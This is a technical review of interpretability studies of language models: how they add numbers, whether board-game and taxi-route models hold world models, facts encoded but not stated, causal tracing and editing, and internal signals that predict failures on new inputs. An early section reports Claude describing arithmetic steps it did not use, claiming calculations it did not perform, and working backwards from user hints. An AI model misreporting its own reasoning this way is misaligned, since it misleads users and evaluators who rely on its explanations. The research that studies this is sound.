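In the third account, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older commercial model, adds numbers along two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other works out the last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, the first path gives about 92 and the second gives a last digit of 5, which together give 95.

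### The method a model describes

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. This doesn't match what they saw inside the model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic without that guidance.

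Anthropic saw a similar mismatch in problems where the model writes out its steps before answering. When the task required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found an internal step for the square root of 64, which matches the written steps. When it required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. If the user gave a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce steps that led to it.

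The addition result is stronger evidence than the cosine result because the researchers found the model using a different method. In the cosine case, they only failed to find a calculation, which is less conclusive because Anthropic says its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. Either way, an evaluator can't certify that a model used the right method just by asking it.

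### How far the accounts conflict

The heuristics and helix studies both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain their disagreement. But Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons by the problems that make them fire, while Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how the model represents numbers and asked what the neurons read from that representation.

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. A neuron that fires whenever the answer ends in 5 is a heuristic in the first account and a reading from the circle of 10 in the second. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that removing the helix from GPT-J's activations for one of the numbers did about as much damage as removing those activations entirely. Any heuristic neurons in that model must therefore get most of their information about the number from the helix. The two paths in Claude look like coarse and fine versions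 of the same idea, and Anthropic's researchers also found parts that behave like the heuristics. But some parts, such as those that respond to numbers starting with a particular digit, were hard to describe with circles.

The main disagreement is over whether all this amounts to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say it doesn't, and regard the circles as only part of a more complex mechanism. Their conclusion depends partly on what counts as a heuristic. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which is about comparing measurements, defines one as a cue that helps predict the model's answer but doesn't implement the full rule. By that standard, a neuron that detects a final 5 is a heuristic. But a set of neurons that covered every last digit and every range of ten would pick out exactly one answer to each sum, and it would be odd not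 to call that an algorithm. Whether a set of rules counts as an algorithm depends on how completely and reliably it covers the problems.

Neither account describes the neurons completely. The helix formula describes GPT-J's most important neurons well enough to keep about 75% of the performance they provide. Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a type if its pattern overlapped with the expected one by more than 60%. Both accounts leave room for a method nobody has thought of, just as the Clock formula left room for the Pizza network's method.

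*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) extended the heuristics account by applying its neuron categories to three Llama models and comparing problems written in symbols, in words and as computer code. Neurons mostly kept their type across the three forms, though less so for division. This suggests that the models use the same mechanism for each form, but it doesn't favor heuristics over the helix, because a shared helix could produce the same result.

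### What each account predicts about mistakes

A better way to compare the accounts is by the mistakes they predict. GPT-J gets 19.5% of two-digit sums wrong. Of its wrong answers that are numbers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the errors of exactly 10 to the last stage, where the model turns the helix into an answer. The circle of 10 has the strongest influence there, so numbers exactly 10 away from the right answer also get high scores. Scores tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the model forgets to carry the 1, a step in the school method. If it did, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the ones digits add up to 10 or more, but they found no significant difference.

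This is a success for internal evidence because it ruled out a plausible explanation and offered a more specific one. But the researchers already knew about the errors when they proposed the new explanation, and the other accounts can explain those errors too. In the two-path account, a rough estimate of 86 instead of 92 would turn 95 into 85. In the heuristics account, the neurons for the last digit could outweigh those for the range.

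Nikankin and colleagues tested two explanations for arithmetic errors in Llama3-8B, using 50 problems it got right and 50 it got wrong. The first was that too few heuristics apply to the problems the model got wrong, but those problems had more matching neurons. The second was that the neurons give the right answer too little support, and the researchers found a slight difference in the expected direction. This explanation doesn't tell an evaluator much, because the model answers wrongly exactly when the right answer gets too little support. It also doesn't identify hard problems before someone runs the model.

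None of the three accounts yields an accuracy figure. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured accuracy by running each model on all 10,000 two-digit sums, and found 80.5% for GPT-J, 77.2% for Pythia and 98.0% for Llama. An explanation would be more useful for problems that nobody has tested, but these three apply to only a limited range of these. GPT-J represents numbers from 100 upward differently from smaller ones, so the two-digit helix may not carry over to three-digit sums. All the models in the heuristics and helix studies also process a number like 158 as a single token. Others, such as Gemma-2-9B, process it one digit at a time and must have an additional way to combine the digits.

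## Whether models of board games and street maps represent what they predict

A network that predicts moves in a game might track the board or rely on patterns in the order of the moves. Researchers say that a network has a "world model" if it represents the situation behind its inputs, such as the position on the board, but they disagree about what evidence would show this. Probes and edits to activations have mostly supported world models, while harder tests of outputs from the same kinds of networks have often given evidence against them.

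### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board to trap lines of the opponent's discs, which then change color. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with about 25 million weights to predict the next move from the moves so far. They never gave the network, Othello-GPT, a board or the rules. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

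On new games, the random-game version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorizing games can't explain the low error rate, because it was still 0.02% when every game with a particular first move was removed from the training data.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than its error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. A probe made from a small neural network got only 1.7% wrong on the random-game version and 9.4% on the championship version. It got about 25% wrong on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe wasn't computing the board by itself.

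To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. In 1,000 cases, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where the edited board could never occur in a legal game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is stronger evidence because the network can't have learned the right moves for impossible boards from examples.

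The linear probe had failed because its labels were "black" and "white". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe works if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move. Since the players alternate, "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a single linear probe can't detect "black" on every turn. A failed probe may therefore only mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

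A successful probe can mislead too, because the list of moves already reveals a lot about the board. For example, outside the four center squares, any square that nobody has played on is empty. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, corrects for this by calculating

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is what simple facts about the input predict and the ceiling is what the full input could predict. For Othello, the floor comes from where players have placed discs. The black/white linear probe scored below this floor, but the mine/theirs probe recovered 92% of the gap. The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board therefore holds up well.

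*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the result to seven language models, including Mistral and Llama 2, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. This makes it less likely that the original result was specific to one network.

### Many local rules

In 2024 another team found that Othello-GPT seems to compute the board state using many separate rules, each covering a few squares. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". The rule doesn't apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board, and it gives the wrong result if B4 or C4 is actually "mine". Later layers usually correct the mistake.

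Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in just three layers detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Ablating one of these neurons usually has only a small effect, which suggests that other neurons do some of the same work. The team couldn't rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later used decision trees to search for such neurons.

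The network computes its board representation with these rules, so they don't show that the representation is an illusion. A person can update the board after each move, but a transformer's early layers can't read the finished board that its later layers computed for the previous move, so a patchwork of rules may be hard to avoid. The rules do make the network more likely to have gaps in unusual positions.

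In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), who also worked on the original Othello-GPT study, accept that a network can combine a world model with brittle heuristics, so that the world model only partly explains its behavior. They define a world model by what is inside the network, not by how well the network performs. A program that looks up every tic-tac-toe position in a table would be perfectly accurate, but they wouldn't say it had a model of the game.

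### Tests that look beyond the next move

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) first argue that counting legal next moves is a weak test of whether a model represents the board. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs until the grid is full, a program that picks columns at random would make a legal move on more than 99% of boards, although it stores nothing about the board.

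They therefore test longer continuations, mainly with transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consists of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest paths, one from "noisy" shortest paths that allow for traffic, and one from random walks. The researchers used two tests:

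- **Compression** checks whether the model treats equivalent situations alike. The researchers take two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. They sample 30 continuations from the model after the first route, and check that every turn also has a probability above 1% after the second. A single turn below 1% fails the pair.
- **Distinction** checks whether the model treats different situations differently. The researchers take routes to two different situations and list continuations that are legal only from the first. They measure how many of these the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second.

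They also added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, then checked whether it still produced a valid route to the destination. They ran the same tests on both versions of Othello-GPT. The table combines their results with Li and colleagues' figures for legal moves and probes in Othello:

| Training data | Legal next moves | Squares or locations read by probe | Compression | Distinction | Valid with 10% detours |
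|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 98.3% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Othello, championships | 94.8% | 90.6% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Taxi, random walks | About 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Taxi, shortest paths | About 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | About 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |

The original result on random Othello games easily passes the harder tests, but the shortest-path taxi model does not. That model found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination, but when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model was much more robust. When the researchers replaced 75% of its turns, 74% of its routes were still valid, or 51% if each replacement was the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability.

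These tests use only the models' outputs, so a better behavioral test was enough to overturn a favorable behavioral score. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) takes this approach further in chess. It searches for legal games that force a model to predict an illegal move, instead of sampling games.

The compression score is harder to interpret than the detour results because the test is so strict. At 40 turns per continuation, 30 continuations contain 1,200 turns, so a 0.06% chance of failure on each turn would be enough to fail half of all pairs. A legal turn also counts as a failure if its probability drops from 1.1% after one route to 0.9% after the other. Despite scoring 0.50, the random-walk model could therefore treat equivalent routes almost identically, which would help explain why it performs so well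 on detours.

### Present, used and used consistently

A successful probe shows that information is present, and an edit that changes the output as predicted shows that the network uses it, at least for the inputs the researcher tried. Neither result shows that the network will use the information in the same way after a detour or an unusual opening. Testing outputs in many situations gives the most direct evidence of that, but it can't show whether the network failed because it lacked the information or because it misused it.

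Capability depends on whether a model uses its internal representation consistently. A taxi model with a perfect internal map still couldn't handle detours if it couldn't use the map after taking one.

Even so, the probes in the table were more informative than the dispute suggests. The two models with probe scores of 98% or more handled detours, and the three with scores of 90% to 92% collapsed. A probe with 91% accuracy misplaces the taxi about once in every eleven turns. For the championship version of Othello-GPT, 90.6% means about six wrong squares per board. Five models are too few to establish a threshold, and nobody had set one beforehand, so it took the output tests to show that 91% wasn't good enough.

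### Why the taxi model takes impossible turns

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The result had streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. It looked much worse than a map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the true map.

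In the most detailed reply, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model's activations and found an accurate map. They could identify the taxi's location at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. A probe could also identify where the move would lead for 89.2% of legal moves from held-out intersections.

They then tested whether the model uses these locations. In 200 cases, they edited the activations to move the taxi's represented location to another intersection one step from its destination. The model's next move was correct for the new location 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used representations of random intersections.

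A separate part of the activations represents the direction of the destination. Removing it left more than 99% of moves legal, but on the longest trips the share of routes that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%. The model therefore uses different mechanisms to stay on the streets and to reach the destination, and an accurate map is not enough for both.

The model fails when its signal for the current intersection weakens. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap, and a weak signal lets the wrong intersection influence the next move. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in ordinary routes and 5.4% in the routes used to draw the map, but they accounted for 57% of the failures.

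Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, the activations identified the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, although 94 of the pairs failed the test. When they lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The model therefore usually represents both routes as ending in the same place, and the failures arise later.

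This is good evidence against the claim that the model has an incoherent map, but it leaves much of the failure unexplained. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, about a third of the way to a perfect score. Success with detours rose from 63% to 72%, about a quarter of the way to 100%. The model also computes its location partly from its record of recent locations, so two routes to the same intersection may still leave it in somewhat different states.

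For the models trained on shortest paths, the internal evidence supports the original criticism. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections met the 90% standard. The earlier probes had scored 91% and 92% on these models, but those scores were averages over all turns, which gives busy intersections more weight. The two studies also used different methods to read the activations, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

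A better internal map doesn't guarantee better navigation, either. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues compared a model trained this way with an ordinary one of the same size. They could read 95% of street connections from its activations, compared with 82% for the ordinary model, but its success rate with detours was only slightly higher, at 78.5% compared with 77.5%. Evaluators still have to test a model on detours to know how well it handles them.

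### Learning new tasks

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested whether a model uses its world model when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained models a little further on 100 labeled examples. They then checked whether a model gave the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

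A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently, where 1 is perfect. The same network without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the model more likely to use the board as a basis for new tasks. However, the test covered only 210 ten-move openings, all reorderings of the same moves.

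The trained models tended to group different boards that allowed the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the models recover only enough of the board to choose a move. The taxi model also groups intersections by their legal turns, but Beckmann and colleagues could still tell nearly all of them apart. They argue that the grouping is useful because a model that confuses two intersections in the same group will still make a legal next move. Grouping alone is therefore weak evidence that a model fails to represent the full board or map.

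The same 2025 study trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fit its answers. Newton's law says the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. They found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simpler method that had access to the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

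Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the model received its data. Each coordinate was given as one of 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn which bins were next to each other, which it did only roughly. They trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added. When a network received only the last two positions, linear probes explained 99.9% of the variation in the force. When it received 100 positions, this fell to about 90%, but the probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly.

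These results show that the original failure was not inevitable for transformers. They are weaker evidence that the two-position networks calculate forces in order to make predictions. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*².

If a network has the two earlier positions and accurately predicts the next one, a weighted sum of the three positions therefore gives the acceleration, and so the force in each direction. That doesn't explain why probes also recovered the overall strength of the force, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether editing the network's representation of the force changed its predictions. The networks that saw more positions and represented ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately, so a benchmark of predicted positions would rank them above the ones that represented Newton's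 forces.

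## Facts a model encodes but does not state

When a language model gets a factual question wrong, its activations may still contain information that favors the right answer. A benchmark would then understate what the model has learned, and internal evidence could correct the score. Researchers have found signs of such hidden knowledge, but they disagree about how much of it can be detected only by examining the model's internals.

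### Ranking answers from outputs and from activations

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers, instead of by the one answer it gives. For each question, they formed every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer and calculated

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

A perfect ranking gives a *K* of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. The scores can come from the model's outputs or from its activations. If scores from activations give a higher average *K* than any scores from outputs, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

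They used about 1,700 questions asking who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician or who wrote a book. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights each question 1,000 times, and another language model graded the answers. In 64% of cases, the model never gave the dataset's answer, so they added it to the list of answers.

Three scores were based on the model's outputs. The first is the probability that the model writes a given answer, and the second adjusts this for length. The third, called P(True), is the probability that the model says yes when shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations after it had processed the question and answer.

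One question asked which company produced the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are Gemma 2 9B's scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
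| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, although it gives even the best answer less than a 50% chance of being right. Always picking the answer that contains the word "Volvo" would also have scored 8/8, so the example is less impressive than it looks.

Across all the questions, the probe beat the best output score for every model and every topic. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the best output score ranked 50% of pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies roughly 50% for Mistral. P(True) was always the best of the output scores, so asking a model to check its answers reveals some knowledge that the answers themselves don't.

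In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one once it was added to the candidates. The figure drops to 7.2% under a stricter test that also requires the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a random ranking with 50 wrong candidates would put the correct answer first only about 2% of the time.

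These findings don't lead to much better answers. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% only when the researchers added the right answer to the samples. Adding it helped Llama by 9.1 percentage points and Gemma by only 3.9, although Gemma had a much larger gap in *K*. A large gap therefore doesn't mean a model has many facts it can recognize but never state.

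### Whether the knowledge is in the model or the probe

A probe trained on labeled answers might learn the facts from the labels. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by removing every test question from the training set. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Halving the training data to 1,000 questions made little difference. The probe therefore can't have memorized who married whom, and the information it uses to classify a new couple must come from the model's activations.

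The probe might partly have learned a general preference for tidy names over odd ones, rather than the facts. The correct answers in its training data were all ones that the model gave by default and that matched the dataset's wording, while the incorrect ones were sampled with much more randomness. A preference for tidy names would raise *K* whenever the wrong candidates look odd, but it wouldn't be enough to rank the right answer above a tidy wrong one like "BMW", so the 9% figure is less vulnerable to this problem than the 40% figure.

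The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labeled questions and the output scores had no training. Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires the probe to beat every possible score based on outputs, but they tested only three. They also trained and tested the probe on the same four topics. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for correct answers transfer poorly to different tasks, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that some early-layer probes that score almost perfectly on simple statements reverse true and false on negated ones.

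In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's outputs. They gave models premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, yes or no. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, answered yes to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%.

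The model's output scores contained more information than its answers. "Yes" always scored higher than "no", but the margin tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Moving the cutoff from zero to about 2.9 therefore raised accuracy to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples did about as well, mostly because it shifted the margins by a similar amount. In this table, the ranking scores are the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one:

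| Model size | Accuracy of written answers | Ranking by output margin | Ranking by probe | Accuracy with a fitted cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-weight model did worse than the 4-billion one largely because 113 of its answers contained neither "yes" nor "no". In both larger models, the probe added almost nothing to the output margin.

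This result doesn't explain away the 40% gap. *K* depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly placed cutoff can't lower it, and P(True) already uses the model's output margin. Villuri and colleagues also didn't rerun the *Inside-Out* experiment, and their tasks were artificial.

Their other controls are more relevant to it. A probe on the smallest model scored 0.962 when the model saw the premises and the conclusion, and still scored 0.817 when it saw only the conclusion. Much of what the probe detected was therefore how plausible a conclusion sounded. When models wrote their own conclusions, a baseline that used ten surface features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Gekhman and colleagues report no comparable tests. A simple one would be to hide the question from the model and check how well the probe still ranks the answers.

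### Whether an unstated fact is a capability

Suppose the probe is right and a model encodes a fact that it never states. One view is that this is not a capability, because the model can't reliably state the fact. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of being correct, 1,000 attempts would produce at least one correct answer about 95% of the time. A user who asks the question will almost certainly never get the right answer, and the probe can't help unless somebody already has that answer to put on the list.

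The other answer is that 1,000 attempts with one prompt test only one set-up. Gekhman and colleagues didn't optimize their prompt, and they say a carefully written one might do significantly better. On this view, the model has the competence but the set-up fails to bring it out. Purely behavioral studies provide good evidence that this is common.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it. It counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly, including two that asked about the fact in reverse. For example, a model might correctly answer "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" but not "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

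GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. The definitions account for some of the gap between encoding and knowing, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 92% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get all four right only 72% of the time. But models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, and no worse when they could choose it from a list, which suggests a problem with recall.

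In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the right answer, usually a few letters or a word. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on longer English answers. However, the cue may give the answer away. Someone who hears that the 1900 Olympics took place in a city starting with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the answer.

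To test this, the researchers compared the right start with a wrong one of the same type that the model rated about equally likely, such as "L" for London. They used only questions where the right start was not among the model's leading candidates. Four models continued the right start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore have some information about the right answer, but the effect is modest. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters without any hint, it gained little, because it usually remained more confident in its own wrong start.

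Recognizing an answer and producing it are best graded as separate capabilities. A model that ranks the right answer first among supplied options can recognize it, and a multiple-choice test can often measure this without a probe. A probe result gives an evaluator a reason to try other prompts, more reasoning time or further training before concluding that a model lacks a fact. This matters most for dangerous information, which a different set-up might bring out. Evaluators should not add the probe's score to the model's benchmark score, because the probe doesn't identify which set-up, if any, would produce the answer.

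### Where models store facts and where edits work

Internal evidence can also mislead when it seems to show exactly where a fact is stored. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. A researcher first runs a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", to which one model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at a few neighboring layers. As in other activation patching, the effect is the share of the lost probability that this recovers, so it is 0.5 if the probability rises to 0.462. On average, the effect was largest in early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The paper also introduced ROME, a method that changes a fact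 by editing the weights of one such layer. Edits worked best in roughly the same places where tracing effects were largest, which the paper presented as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

That comparison averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the result held for each fact separately. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to replace it with a falsehood, for instance that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They repeated the edit at nine layers and measured how close the probability of the false answer came to 1.

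If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect. But the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

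Edits averaged above 96% success at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so one could object that tracing had little left to explain. But they also tested other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in an artificial task that used the same noise as the tracing. Other measures of success, a second model and a second dataset gave similar results.

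Hase and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that transformers build up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute, even if the original fact was stored elsewhere. They admit that this is still puzzling, because later layers depend on correct information from earlier ones. The second is that tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing shows which weights someone can change to get a different answer.

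Later work mostly supports their caution, with some exceptions:

- **Rewording changes the location.** *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded.
- **The answer depends on the model.** *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing results closely matched the best layers for editing in one of them, LLaDA, with a correlation of 0.98. In the other, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, even though three methods of locating facts agreed with one another.
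- **A more detailed explanation can help.** *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) edited facts about athletes using components that researchers had picked out by manually analyzing the mechanism. This did less damage to the model's other abilities than using causal tracing or not localizing at all. On a second set of facts, the choice of method made little difference to general ability.

Causal tracing is still used, and Barez and colleagues list a newer editing method, AlphaEdit, that relies on it. They describe localization as a useful starting point, but one that doesn't explain how a model computes or represents a fact, partly because models can store the same information in several places.

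The same redundancy makes it hard to certify from internal evidence that a model no longer has a dangerous piece of knowledge. Editing the layer where tracing found the knowledge doesn't establish that it is gone, and a model that no longer states a fact may still recognize it. In the athlete experiment, only the edits based on manual analysis fully carried over to multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had to run that behavioral test to find out.

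## Predicting failures on new inputs from internal signals

Internal evidence would have a clear advantage over a benchmark if researchers could use it to predict where a high score will not carry over to new inputs. Several teams have tried to predict a model's behavior under distribution shift from its internals. Some of their predictions were better than those based on ordinary test scores or the model's confidence in its answers.

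### Checking for the usual mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether individual answers from a language model would be right. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks:

- Names: two people are working together and one of them decides to give something away. The model has to name the other person.
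- Prices: the model has to decide whether an item's price lies between two limits.
- Cities: the model has to name the country a city is in.
- Exam questions: the model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects.
- Harry Potter: the model has instructions to pretend it knows nothing about the Harry Potter books, and a user asks which book a passage comes from.

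For each task, earlier research proposed a simple causal account with at least one intermediate variable. In the names task, the variable is whether the correct name comes first or second. Huang and colleagues used prompts the model had answered correctly to locate the part of the activations that carries this variable.

Their main method is called counterfactual simulation. Suppose a new prompt is about Ann and Ben, and the model answers "Ann", the first name. The researchers copy the relevant part of the activation from this run into the model's run on an older prompt about Carla and Dev, where the right answer was "Dev". If the model now answers "Carla", the copied activation carried the value "first". They repeat this with other old prompts, and the more often the output changes as expected, the more likely they consider "Ann" to be right. This assumes that a model is more reliable when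 it uses the mechanism behind its earlier correct answers.

Value probing is an alternative that takes less compute. The researchers train a linear classifier to read "first" or "second" from the same part of the activations. If the classifier is unsure, they predict the model's answer is more likely to be wrong. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be hard to collect for a model that rarely fails.

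Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two simpler ones. The first was the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the words of its own answer, which they calculated in four ways. The second was an ordinary probe trained on right and wrong answers, using activations at the last token of the prompt. They graded each method by its chance of ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

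### Results when the inputs change

On the original kinds of input, the simpler methods often did just as well. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on names, compared with 0.935 for confidence. But the ordinary probe beat it on prices, 0.955 to 0.907, and confidence was slightly better on exam questions.

The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that left the task the same but lowered the model's accuracy. They made two changes per task, and counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten cases. These are the results for seven of them, with the best of the four confidence scores in each case:

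| Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with the prompt in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Cities, after two examples from Suriname | 90% → 72% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions with a misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
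| Harry Potter, longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The prices task shows why an evaluator should test a signal on changed inputs. The ordinary probe did better than the other method before the currency changed, but much worse than it afterwards.

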